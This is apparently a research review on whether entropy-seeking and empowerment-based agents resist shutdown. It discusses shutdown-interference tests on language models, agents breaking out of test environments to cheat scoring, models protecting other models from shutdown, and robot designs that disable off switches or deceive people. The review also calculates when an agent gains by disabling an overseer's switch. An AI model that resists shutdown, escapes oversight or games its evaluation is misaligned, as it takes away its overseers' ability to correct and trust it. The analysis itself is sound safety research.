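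The earlier derivation's conclusion that no future could be worse than being off holds when the agent chooses from a list of separate actions, because the entropy of such a choice is never negative. But the robot's motor commands are continuous, and the entropy of a continuous choice can be negative. In the standard version of this robot, each command lies between −1 and 1. An even choice over the whole range has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, but an even choice over less than half of it has negative entropy. A robot that could stay upright only by controlling every joint precisely might therefore score higher by falling over, if death still counted as zero. The trained robots evidently found ways of walking that left room for variety, but a machine with a task that demands more precision might not.

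### When noise competes with survival

The agents described so far had β = 0. With a higher β, unpredictable outcomes can pull an agent away from safety.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this by making one of the four rooms noisy. Whatever action the agent chose there, it moved at random to a neighbouring square or stayed where it was. In the middle of the room, each step had nine equally likely outcomes, which added 2.2β nats. The agent spent more time in the room as β rose and less as γ rose. In a noisy room it can reach food only by luck, and a far-sighted agent gives more weight to the danger of starving.

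They also made the right half of the cart's track noisy, so that a chosen force sometimes failed to act. At β = 0, the agent avoided that half more as the failure rate rose. At β = 1, it preferred the noisy half most at an intermediate failure rate, probably because a force that fails half the time is the least predictable and adds as much as 0.69 nats of entropy, while one that always fails adds none. For some combinations of β and failure rate, the extra time in the noisy half considerably shortened the agent's life.

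Seeking noise was less dangerous for the walking robot. When noise disturbed its movements in half of the arena, robots with a higher β spent more time there, but this had little effect on how long they survived. When the noise was stronger, robots with a low β stayed in the quiet half, where they were less likely to fall.

Noise also explains why the agent in the five-state example by Viteri and colleagues usually doesn't discover the unknown fact. It can instead take an action whose random outcome gives ln 2 nats of entropy, and every state that follows is absorbing, so the agent has no later choices that the information could improve.

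An agent with a high β and a short horizon might therefore fail to protect itself from shutdown because it seeks noise, not because it defers to its operators. The same agent could move away from a working off switch or stay beside it, depending on where the noise was.

### Other agents and opponents

A single agent in an empty arena has no other agent to compete with for resources, and researchers have mostly studied groups to answer other questions. In *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025), a population of simple agents that maximize causal path entropy organized itself into a large polymer-like structure. The attraction between the agents came from the entropy of their possible paths, with no explicit bonding force. This result is about how the agents arrange themselves in space, and is little evidence of whether they would take resources from one another.

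In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) recalled a program he wrote in 1980 to play the board game Othello. It scored each position by adding up several features and learned how much weight to give each one. The program improved greatly when he added a feature equal to the number of moves available to it minus the number available to its opponent. After that, nobody in his university department could beat it, and its opponents often had only one or two legal moves.

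Hibbard's program played to win, so its options were a means to winning, as in the theorems on instrumental convergence. Its formula also subtracted the opponent's moves, and MOP has no such term. With β = 0, a MOP agent has no reason to restrict a rival unless the rival's choices affect the agent's own future. They easily could when both need the same food, but none of the MOP simulations includes a rival that eats.

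### The missing experiment

In every MOP world with food, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues capped the agent's energy storage at 100 units in the four rooms, and usually 15 for the mouse and 400 for the robot. The food never ran out. The agents refuelled, but they couldn't have hoarded energy beyond those limits. None of these experiments, nor the related one with a pet behind a fence, includes a person who can switch the agent off.

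The four-room world could supply both tests with a few changes. Suppose an overseer switches the agent off permanently with probability 0.01 per step, and reaching a lever on one square disables the switch. If we ignore walls and hunger, an agent with nine actions and γ = 0.99 has a future value of about 110 nats with the switch working and 220 with it disabled. The lever is at most about 14 steps away. Going straight to it from that distance gives up all action entropy on the way and risks shutdown at each step, but still has a value of about 166 nats. An agent that solves the equation exactly should therefore go to the lever from anywhere in the arena.

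A test for hoarding needs both fuel and tools, because the formula makes different predictions for them. Fuel prolongs the agent's life, but steps far in the future count for little. If no more food were available, raising the agent's energy from 100 units to 200 would add 51 nats, but raising it from 1,000 to 2,000 would add less than 0.01. Tools give the agent new actions, and at γ = 0.99 each doubling of the number of actions adds about 69 nats to a safe future.

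| Change to the four-room world | What it tests | Prediction for an exact MOP agent |
|---|---|---|
| A lever disables the overseer's switch | Whether the agent acts against shutdown | Seeks out the lever from anywhere |
| The lever does nothing | Whether something else about that square attracts the agent | Visits the square about as often as similar ones |
| A random battery fault replaces the overseer, and the lever prevents it | Whether it matters that a person causes the shutdown | Behaves exactly as it does with the overseer |
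| The switch causes a ten-step pause | Whether the agent tolerates interruptions | A direct walk to the lever pays only from within about 8 steps |
| Food is finite and the energy store has no cap | Whether the agent hoards fuel | Gains little from storing more than several hundred units |
| Tools add new actions | Whether the agent hoards tools | Keeps gaining from each doubling of its actions |
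| A second creature needs the same food | Whether the agent deprives others | Depends on β and on how the creature affects the agent's own future |

The first six predictions come from the formula, so solving this world exactly would mainly check the arithmetic and show what hunger and walls change. Training agents in it would be more informative. One group could encounter the overseer throughout training and another only afterwards, so that the second group would have learned to avoid starvation but would have no experience of the switch.

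A survival agent and a random agent should face the same tests. If the survival agent disabled the switch as often as the MOP agent, the experiment would support the claim that agents that value survival resist shutdown, but it wouldn't show that path entropy has a distinct effect. The tools would better distinguish the two agents, since a survival agent gains nothing from an action that doesn't prolong its life. If a trained MOP agent fed itself reliably but left the lever alone even after many shutdowns in training, that would count against applying the calculations to agents that learn.

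## Behaviour of trained systems not built to maximize path entropy

Some trained systems have avoided dying in games, and others have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. None of them was trained to maximize path entropy, so their behaviour is relevant only to Wissner-Gross's broader conjecture about intelligent systems.

### Game agents that seek novelty

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, without showing them any score. The only reward was the agent's own surprise at what happened next:

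r = −log p(next observation | present observation, action)

Here p comes from a model of the game that the agent learns as it plays. In practice, Burda and colleagues used the squared error of the model's predictions.

They also removed the signal that marks the end of a game, because it can give away the goal. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent whose only reward is one point for every step it stays alive will score well. Without the signal, death is just a jump from one scene to another. The agents learned to avoid it anyway, because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen so often that it no longer surprised them. In Breakout, a long run leaves a complicated pattern of bricks, and losing the last life restores the uniform wall.

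MOP would not predict that the curious agents avoid death. If dying returns the player to the start with the same actions available, a MOP agent that counts only its own choices (β = 0) loses nothing by dying. The curious agents avoided death because it returned them to a part of the game they already knew, and they would have had a reason to seek it out if it had led somewhere unfamiliar.

The average reward for a step is the entropy of the next observation plus a term that measures how far the agent's predicted probabilities are from the true ones. The second term shrinks as the agent learns, whereas path entropy does not. In a game without randomness, the second term is the whole reward, so a region the agent can predict perfectly gives no reward, however many paths run through it.

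In a random environment the first term remains, and curiosity starts to resemble the state-entropy part of MOP. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this by putting a television in a maze and giving the agents an action that changed the channel at random. The agents took much longer to learn to reach the goal, though some eventually reached it consistently.

### The entropy bonus in reinforcement learning

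Many reinforcement learning algorithms reward varied actions by adding an entropy bonus to the task reward. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) explained in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* that whether this gives the agent a reason to stay alive depends on where the bonus enters the calculation.

In algorithms such as A3C, the bonus only encourages the agent to spread its choices in the state it is in now. It does not count toward the estimated value of later states, so the agent gets no credit for reaching a state where it will have more choices, and shutdown costs it no future bonuses. Soft actor-critic, the method behind MOP's walking robot, also adds the entropy of every later step to the value. The agent then maximizes

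E[ Σ γ^t ( r_t + α H(A | s_t) ) ]

where r_t is the task reward. This is MOP with β = 0 and a task added, and its horizon is as long as γ allows.

Yu and colleagues tested the difference on a row of five positions. The agent receives a reward of −0.05 per step until it reaches the far end, where the episode stops, so it should go straight there. But with an entropy weight α of 0.2, choosing at random adds an entropy bonus of 0.2 × ln 2 ≈ 0.14 per step. Each step then gives a net reward of about 0.09, which the agent stops receiving when it finishes the task. Agents trained with this fixed weight made hardly any progress. For an agent choosing at random, the incentive to prolong the episode disappears once α falls below about 0.07.

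They saw something similar in a two-legged robot that earned rewards for walking forward. Partway through training it did the splits and stayed there, collecting entropy bonuses until time ran out. The training software gradually lowered α, but the robot took a long time to unlearn the habit.

Two changes to the algorithm counteracted the effect. One leaves entropy out of the value estimates, and the other subtracts the bonus's running average so that the bonus averages zero. The second is consistent with the earlier finding that MOP agents stop favouring survival unless the objective counts entropy in absolute terms. Yu and colleagues also noted that an agent tends to end the episode too early when its entropy is negative, which could happen with the walking robot.

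These experiments are the best evidence here that a long-horizon entropy term can make a trained agent prolong its own activity at the expense of its task. A one-step entropy bonus gives the agent no reason to do this, and even a long-horizon term has little effect if it is small compared with the task reward.

### Palisade's shutdown tests

Language models learn from text, human feedback and many kinds of tasks, and nobody knows exactly what goals they end up with. They are unlikely to maximize the entropy of their own outputs, because a model that did would choose its words almost at random whenever nothing was at stake, and it would be useless for solving maths problems. An entropy objective defined over plans or outcomes is harder to rule out.

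Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, ran the best-known shutdown tests in 2025. As Thorstad describes them, the researchers asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems and to run a command each time they wanted the next one. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

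When the user's prompt told the models to allow shutdown, the rate of interference with shutdown fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown had priority over everything else. *Existential Indifference* (2026) cites rates of up to 97% under explicit instructions not to interfere, so the result varies considerably with the setup. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* presented the findings as a possible "survival drive".

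Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation, which is that the user had asked the model both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop it from finishing, without making clear which mattered more. The team built a similar environment and applied a stricter standard, counting anything except immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance. Given only an advance warning that it should comply, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied 84% of the time. In the remaining cases, it always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress in its written reasoning.

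Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It did so again when the team told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, over 500 runs each.

The most informative test here kept the original, unclear instructions but moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. An entropy-seeking agent would lose as many future choices by being shut down after the maths task as before it, but a model trying to finish the task would have no further reason to stay on.

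Commenters on the post disagreed about what the results imply. One argued that the models had recognized that avoiding shutdown helps with a goal, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, and that clear instructions merely outweighed it. A defender of the team's reading replied that this narrow reasoning, about one task in one situation, differs from a general tendency to self-preservation acquired in training. The narrow reasoning was enough to explain the results, though they didn't rule out the general tendency.

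Shutdown avoidance that serves only a specific task could still become dangerous if the task grew. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) points out that an agent sent to fetch coffee needs to survive only until it has done so, whereas a goal that covers long periods and many situations would give it a lasting reason to survive. A model with such a goal might resist shutdown almost as persistently as an entropy-seeking agent, but to achieve its goal rather than to maximize path entropy.

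Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks this gives little support to the claim that future systems would resist when their actions would lead to catastrophe. Nothing in Palisade's task would cause significant harm, and most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were clarified came from Grok 4. He suggests that the other twelve models' results could well be read as evidence against widespread shutdown resistance. That reading seems fair when the request is clear, but an operator in a hurry may not word it carefully.

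*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. It rated the case for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use.

### Newer tests

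*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work, mostly on programming, and asked seven newer models what to do next. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6% on a second set and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on the second set.

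Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on that set rose to 47.5%. But ignoring a request of unknown origin can be sensible. When the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none.

In all three settings, the models resisted least when the message said the task had been cancelled. This fits task goals better than path entropy, because cancelling a task removes the reason to finish it but leaves the agent's other possible futures unchanged. The comparison is imperfect because that message, unlike most of the others, didn't tell the agent to stop. A separate model sorted the reasons the agents gave for continuing, and the common ones were that the request looked suspicious, that the task came first or that the work was nearly done. Many agents gave no reason, and Biyani and colleagues caution that these labels don't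 establish what motivated the agents.

A test of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by the Chinese safety organization Fangcun AI in October 2026 followed the same pattern as Palisade's. According to *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, the model disabled the shutdown script in 39% of trials when it received only a warning, and in 2.56% when it was clearly instructed to allow shutdown.

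Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models a task that would lead to another model being shut down. All seven acted to protect the other model, against their instructions. The goal of finishing the assigned task can't explain this, because finishing it meant letting the shutdown happen. Maximizing path entropy doesn't explain it well either, since saving another model does not obviously give the first one more choices.

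### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026, AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic also got out of their test environments, The Decoder reported. In the best-documented case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On the surface, these incidents resemble Wissner-Gross's prediction about boxed AIs.

The investigators attributed the break-in mainly to a narrower motive, an effort to understand how the test was scored (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026; see also noze, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*). Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to prepare the report. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, described days of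 coordinated work to get the scoring program to accept cheats.

An entropy-seeking agent would try to leave a small enclosure even without a test to pass, and once outside it would have little reason to keep working on the test. These agents left to do better on the test. This motive is somewhat uncertain, because 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake. Early reports also gave a slightly different motive, stealing the test's solutions, but both accounts trace the escape to the test.

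### Telling task goals from path entropy

In most of these cases, people could have used the entropy argument to predict the behaviour correctly while being wrong about its cause. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment where their predictions differ.

One way to test whether a model is pursuing its task or path entropy is to make shutdown a condition of success. Suppose the model gets full marks only if it is off by a certain time, but can easily stay on. A model pursuing the task should let itself be switched off, while an entropy-seeking agent should stay on even though this lowers its mark.

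A second test would announce a permanent shutdown after the task is finished, without telling the model whether to accept it. Google DeepMind's version included an instruction to shut down, which could have hidden a weak preference for staying on. If models regularly prevented the shutdown when they had nothing left to do, task goals would no longer be enough to explain their behaviour.

That would still leave ordinary self-preservation as an alternative explanation to path entropy. *Existential Indifference* describes a test for self-preservation by Migliarini and colleagues, in which a model judges a software upgrade once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers look for costs of upgrading that the model invents in the first role and dismisses in the second. Such a bias would suggest that the model favours its own survival, but it wouldn't show whether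 the model values survival for the choices it brings.

To find that out, researchers could adapt the tool test proposed for the four-room world and vary how much the model could do if it stayed on. In the earlier example of a machine with an overseer, the probability of disabling the switch at each step rises from 0.47 with two ordinary actions to 0.66 with four and 0.78 with eight. For an agent choosing at random, it falls from 0.33 to 0.11 because there are more actions to choose from. Self-preservation alone would not make the probability rise with the number of actions. If a model that had finished its work resisted shutdown more strongly the more tools it would keep, and then used those tools in varied ways for no further purpose, that would be good evidence that it was pursuing something like path entropy.

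## Experiments with objectives that count other agents' options

If an entropy-seeking agent resists its overseer because its objective counts only its own future, a natural remedy is to count the overseer's future too. Several researchers have built or analysed agents whose objectives include someone else's options, mostly to make the agents helpful rather than to make them accept shutdown.

### A pet behind a fence

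Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tried the idea with MOP. Their agent shares an arena with a pet that moves at random. A fence across the arena stops the pet but not the agent, and the agent can open or close it with a lever in one corner. The pet's position is part of the agent's state, so the pet's unpredictability adds to the state entropy, which the objective weights by β.

At β = 0, the fence was open about half the time. Pressing the lever was just another action available to the agent, and the pet spent most of its time on the side where it started. At β = 1, the agent kept the fence open almost all the time, although this meant giving up most lever presses and the action entropy they provided. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism.

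Opening the fence doesn't yet amount to concern for the pet, because the agent gains only from the pet's randomness. Suppose the pet stands next to a closed fence that blocks three of its nine moves. The entropy of the pet's next position is then ln 6 ≈ 1.79 nats instead of ln 9 ≈ 2.20, so opening the fence adds 0.41 nats at that step. Suppose the agent could instead use the lever to start a lamp that changes at random among nine colours, but couldn't do both. The lamp would add 2.20 nats at every step, so the agent would start the lamp and leave the pet shut in.

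A pet with a fixed goal would do even worse. If it always walked straight to its bowl, it would add no entropy, like the predictable operator in the earlier example, so the agent would not value its freedom even if the fence stood between it and the bowl.

The arena has no off switch. In the earlier overseer example, which does have one, the machine was more likely than not to disable the switch at each step, even at β = 1. Its own choices count in full, so it values its survival for its own sake and not as a means of helping anyone.

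### Assistants that maximize someone else's options

Empowerment counts only the futures an agent can control. A lamp takes no actions, so it has no empowerment. An assistant that maximized another agent's empowerment would therefore ignore the lamp, and it might open the fence even for a pet that knew where it was going.

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes empowerment as a general guide for robots that work with people. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani used empowerment to express three similar aims (self-preservation, protecting the human partner and responding to the human's actions) and illustrated them in small proof-of-principle scenarios. The robot doesn't need to understand human language or conventions. It protects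 a person by maintaining that person's empowerment, which injury or death would reduce.

Self-preservation is a separate aim here, so how the robot treats an off switch depends on how its designers weight the three aims. A working switch gives the person another way to influence the robot, which favours not disabling it. But once the person uses the switch, the robot no longer responds to anything, so maximizing responsiveness favours a switch that works but is never pressed.

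Empowerment is hard to compute, and later work used substitutes. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, report that Du and colleagues' *Assistance via Empowerment* (2020) measured how widely the final states vary when the person acts at random. Used alone, such a measure would bring back the problem with the lamp. A person choosing at random between two places two metres apart produces a variance of 1 square metre, while a person on a raft that drifts ten metres left or right by chance produces 100 despite having no control.

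Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to increase the number of choices available to another agent. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) says this objective is simpler to compute because it depends only on the other agent's states, not its actions. Yang and colleagues also point out that, when a measure is based on which states remain reachable, a person might reach many of those states only because someone else takes them there. For example, a passenger in a car may end up anywhere in town without having any say in the route. This weakness may also apply to the objective Franzmeyer and colleagues used.

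Yang and colleagues also list uses of empowerment to coordinate several agents, including a 2016 proposal by Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton for companion characters in video games. But most work on empowerment-based assistants involved one assistant and one person, or treated anyone else as an opponent, so it couldn't show what happens when helping one person harms another.

### What happens to bystanders

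Yang and colleagues used five-by-five grid worlds to test whether an assistant that helps one person disempowers another. Each grid contains a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander walk toward their own goals, and when either reaches a goal, a new one appears elsewhere. They trained the assistant either to maximize the user's empowerment, looking three steps ahead, or to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment over the episode than it did with an assistant that acted at random.

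They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

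The difference between the objectives is small enough to be chance in the first two rows but not in the last two. The layouts were the same for both objectives, so the difference in the last two rows must come from how the assistant behaved.

The assistant's objective left out the bystander's options but did not reward harming the bystander. In one layout, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them. It pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start. The assistant could have moved the box at any time but never did, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

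Freezing the bystander removes all of its influence over the three steps the measure covers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant did this because it treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. The empowerment-maximizing assistant calculated the user's options assuming the bystander would move at random, so it had already allowed for interference. The 27% may also look better than it should if the random assistant used for comparison sometimes froze the bystander, since that would lower the baseline.

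A later experiment gave the assistant a joint objective that adds the user's and the bystander's empowerment with equal weights. In 106 of 110 layouts, an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%. It also significantly reduced the user's success in reaching goals. Someone has to choose the weights, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

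The assistants in these experiments can't die or be turned off. The objective suggests that a helpful assistant would have reason to disable an off switch held by a bystander, because shutdown would reduce the user's options and the objective wouldn't count the bystander's choice. If the user held the switch, using it would at least count as one of the user's options.

### Adding up the power of many people

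Equal weights allow the assistant to take one bit of empowerment from one person whenever it can give another person more than one bit. Heitzig and Potham designed an objective in 2025 that limits such trades, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives it more fully. Their robot's only goal is to increase and preserve human power.

They define a goal as a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. For each possible goal, C is the probability that the person attains it, discounted for delay. It takes into account how people really behave, including their mistakes. A person's power, in bits, is

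I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over possible goals

Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, which gives someone who can bring about any one of k outcomes for certain log₂ k bits of power. Power is lower when chance determines the outcome. In the earlier room where an agent moves at random to one of eight places, each place has a probability of 1/8. If we ignore discounting, the sum is 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8, and the power is −3 bits. For the same room, the MOP objective with β = 1 adds 3 bits of state entropy per step.

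To combine people, they use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people

where ξ sets how strongly the robot protects those with the least power. At ξ = 1, reducing one person from a single binary choice to none is a loss that the robot can't make up by giving one other person in the same position any amount of power.

Gains to two other people can outweigh that loss, though. If three people have two options each, the robot raises P by leaving the first person with only one option and giving the other two five each. Preventing the robot from taking away one person's last choice in exchange for gains to a million others would require ξ of about 20, and the robot would then attend almost entirely to whoever had the least power.

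When the robot divides resources between two people, it splits them equally unless power rises steeply with wealth. If power grows with the square of a person's share, the robot can prefer to give everything to one of them.

The robot may also deceive people for their own benefit. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, two people can each cooperate or defect. If they know what to expect of each other, one is certain to get what they want and the other has a one-in-three chance. If each wrongly believes that the other will defect, both cooperate, and each has a three-in-four chance. The robot prefers the second outcome, so it would encourage the false beliefs if it could. Nothing in this objective rules out deceiving the robot's programmers, which corrigibility forbids.

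In the 2025 paper's one learning experiment, a person in a grid world couldn't get past a locked door, and the robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This improves on the pet experiment because the robot helped someone with a definite destination. But the world had only one person and no off switch.

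### A pause button and a destroy button

Heitzig and Potham mathematically analysed a robot that can enable or disable two buttons. One lets a person pause and restart the robot, and the other destroys it for good. They conclude that the robot will usually disable the destroy button but leave the pause button working, unless it expects people to pause it too often or its help matters too much.

How often is too often? Suppose a person can attain y goals with the robot's help and x without it. In the simplest version (ξη = 1, where η is a further parameter that discourages large changes in power over time), the robot keeps the discounted sum of 1/(number of attainable goals) as low as it can. A working pause button adds one goal, since the person might want the robot paused. The term for each step is therefore 1/(y + 1) instead of 1/y while the robot runs, but it rises to 1/(x + 1) while the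 robot is paused. If the person pauses the robot with probability p per step, Heitzig and Potham's equations imply that the robot prefers a working pause button to having neither button when

γp < (x + 1) / ( y(y − x) )

At γ = 0.99, this gives the following limits.

| Goals attainable with the robot | Goals attainable without it | Highest chance of a pause per step that the robot accepts |
|---|---|---|
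| 100 | 90 | 9.2% |
| 100 | 50 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.10% |

The first row matches Heitzig and Potham's own simulation, which put the limit at about 1 in 11. The other rows are less reassuring because they show that the robot accepts less interruption the more a person depends on it. The limit also falls as the person's other options multiply, because the pause button always counts as only one extra goal.

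Their 2025 paper gave a more favourable figure. With y = 100 and a 1% chance per step of each button being pressed, the robot disabled both buttons only when x was below about 1. The equations in the 2026 paper put that threshold at about 49, so a robot that slightly more than doubled what a person could do would disable its pause button to avoid a 1% risk per step.

The robot leaves the destroy button working in fewer cases because the button's effect is permanent. In the same example, the robot does so only if its help makes almost no difference. Even if the chance of someone pressing the button falls to 0.1% per step, x has to be at least 92.

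Unlike a MOP agent, this robot places no value on its own choices, and it protects itself mainly because people can do more with its help. Heitzig and Potham list protecting its own existence among the expected behaviours, and they doubt whether refusing to be paused is undesirable when it increases human power. But the robot uses its own model of the world to judge whether refusing would increase human power. People often want to stop a machine because they think its model is wrong, and a robot that overestimated how much it helped would be especially reluctant to let them. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models. They suggest building in a small probability that the robot will fail or become corrupted, which should make it less willing to let people depend on it.

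An agent may gather power to expand other people's options. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot opening a series of boxes full of switches that each control some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half the switches. The robot gives those to the person it serves and keeps the rest, because handing over switches the person can't use would delay opening the next box. It therefore ends up with more power than that person. It would also operate its own switches if it had to do so to reach the next box.

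### What people can do and what they want

None of these measures of options depends on what a person currently wants. If someone pressed the destroy button, a corrigible robot would respect that decision. Heitzig and Potham's robot counts being destroyed as one of a hundred goals the person can attain, so the button adds to the person's power only until someone presses it. The robot weighs that goal against everything the person could do later with its help.

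A more extreme example is a pill that would put a person into a permanent coma. Having the pill gives the person one more option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. If the person can otherwise attain 100 goals, the robot offers the pill only if the chance that they will take it is below about one in a million. Most people would approve of that caution, but the same reasoning applies to any irreversible choice that leaves someone with fewer options, however much they want it.

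The robot responds to people's commands because a person who can direct it can attain more goals. It may ask for confirmation first. In an example with two possible commands and a 10% chance of human error at each step, asking once raises the discounted probability of the right result from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because the person may fail to confirm a correct command. The robot eventually obeys because otherwise the person couldn't attain the goal.

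Results also depend on which goals are on the list. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list may divide some kinds of goals much more finely than others. If watching each of a thousand television channels counts as a separate goal, a person locked in a room with a television has about 10 bits of power. Someone free to choose among eight careers has only 3 bits if the list contains no other goals. Thorstad raised the same problem with Dreamland, but here it applies to the people the robot is supposed to help.

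Heitzig and Potham suggest a possible compromise in which the robot learns which goals people probably have and gives those more weight. That would bring measured options closer to what people want, but it wouldn't settle whose wishes come first. In all four conditions in Yang and colleagues' grids, the assistant that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander more often than the assistant that didn't know the goal.

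## Formal proposals for making an entropy-seeking agent accept shutdown

Researchers have proposed several ways to build an agent that lets people switch it off, and most are precise enough to combine with MOP's equations. The papers don't consider entropy-seeking agents, so the small worked examples below and the figures for the machine with four ordinary actions are original calculations. The theorems and experimental results come from the papers. Unless stated otherwise, γ is still 0.9, shutdown is permanent and only the machine's own choices count.

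### Paying the machine to be switched off

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI under guard, with someone ready to set off explosives at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would try to take control of the explosives or the guard. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

Soares and colleagues studied a simple version in which the agent acts, its programmers press a button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent is scored on its normal goal if the button isn't pressed, and receives a fixed score c for shutting down if it is. They proved that the agent will give up some of its score to prevent the press if c is too low, and to cause it if c is too high.

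For example, suppose the agent earns 10 from normal work if the shutdown button isn't pressed and c if it is, and there is a 50% chance of a press. By giving up 1 unit of normal earnings, the agent can cut that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. It will give up the unit to prevent a press if c is below 7.75, and to cause one if c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues suggested setting c to what the agent could earn without a press, which here is 10, so the agent does neither.

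In MOP the payoff is a one-off bonus, in nats, for being off. Take first the machine that has its own off action. If the bonus equals the value of running, the off action is as good as the other four, and the equation becomes

V = ln(5e^(0.9V)), so V = 10 ln 5 ≈ 16.1

The agent then chooses evenly among five actions, one of which is shutting itself down, so it shuts down on 20% of steps and runs for five steps on average. A smaller bonus lets it run longer but leaves it more inclined to resist an overseer.

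| Bonus for being off, in nats | Chance per step of using its own off action | Chance per step of disabling an overseer's switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in a million | 66% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 28% |
| 15 | 15% | 9% |
| 20 | 40% | 1.3% |

The two columns describe different machines. Building only the second kind, where the overseer alone can press the switch, removes the problem of the machine switching itself off. If the bonus exactly equals the value of running (14.85 nats here), the machine gains nothing by avoiding a press, and it disables the switch with probability 0.09 per step. The earlier machine, whose model left out the overseer, disabled the switch at the same rate, because a fully compensated press affects the machine's plans no more than one it doesn't know about. Two other proposals lead to the same equation. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al.,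 2017) mentions making the agent believe that shutdown is impossible. Hudson's 2025 transformation trains agents to act as if they could reject shutdown requests without penalty, and then to accept the requests when they come.

A probability of 0.09 per step is still high enough that, about half the time, the machine disables the switch before the overseer uses it. An ordinary maximizer that was indifferent between disabling the switch and leaving it alone could always leave it alone, but MOP's optimal policy spreads probability over all the actions it rates as equally good. Indifference therefore removes the motive for tampering without stopping the machine from sometimes disabling the switch.

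The bonus also has to be the right size. At 20 nats, the machine values a press more than running. If it has a sixth action that alarms the overseer into pressing the switch, it takes that action on 35% of steps, about twice as often as a random agent. The right size can also change. If new tools give the machine eight ordinary actions and the bonus stays at 14.85, the probability of disabling the switch rises from 0.09 to 0.31. Armstrong's later version of the proposal uses a correcting term that changes with the value of running. This works better for path entropy than for most goals because path entropy has a formula, but someone still has to keep the model behind the formula accurate.

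An agent that doesn't care whether its shutdown switch is pressed also has no reason to keep the switch working. *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, lists wanting to preserve the switch among the method's goals. Compensation alone doesn't achieve this here. If the switch is broken and the repair takes one step, the compensated machine repairs it by chance with probability 0.09 per step. If the repair takes ten steps in which the machine can do nothing else, the probability falls to about 1 in 8,000.

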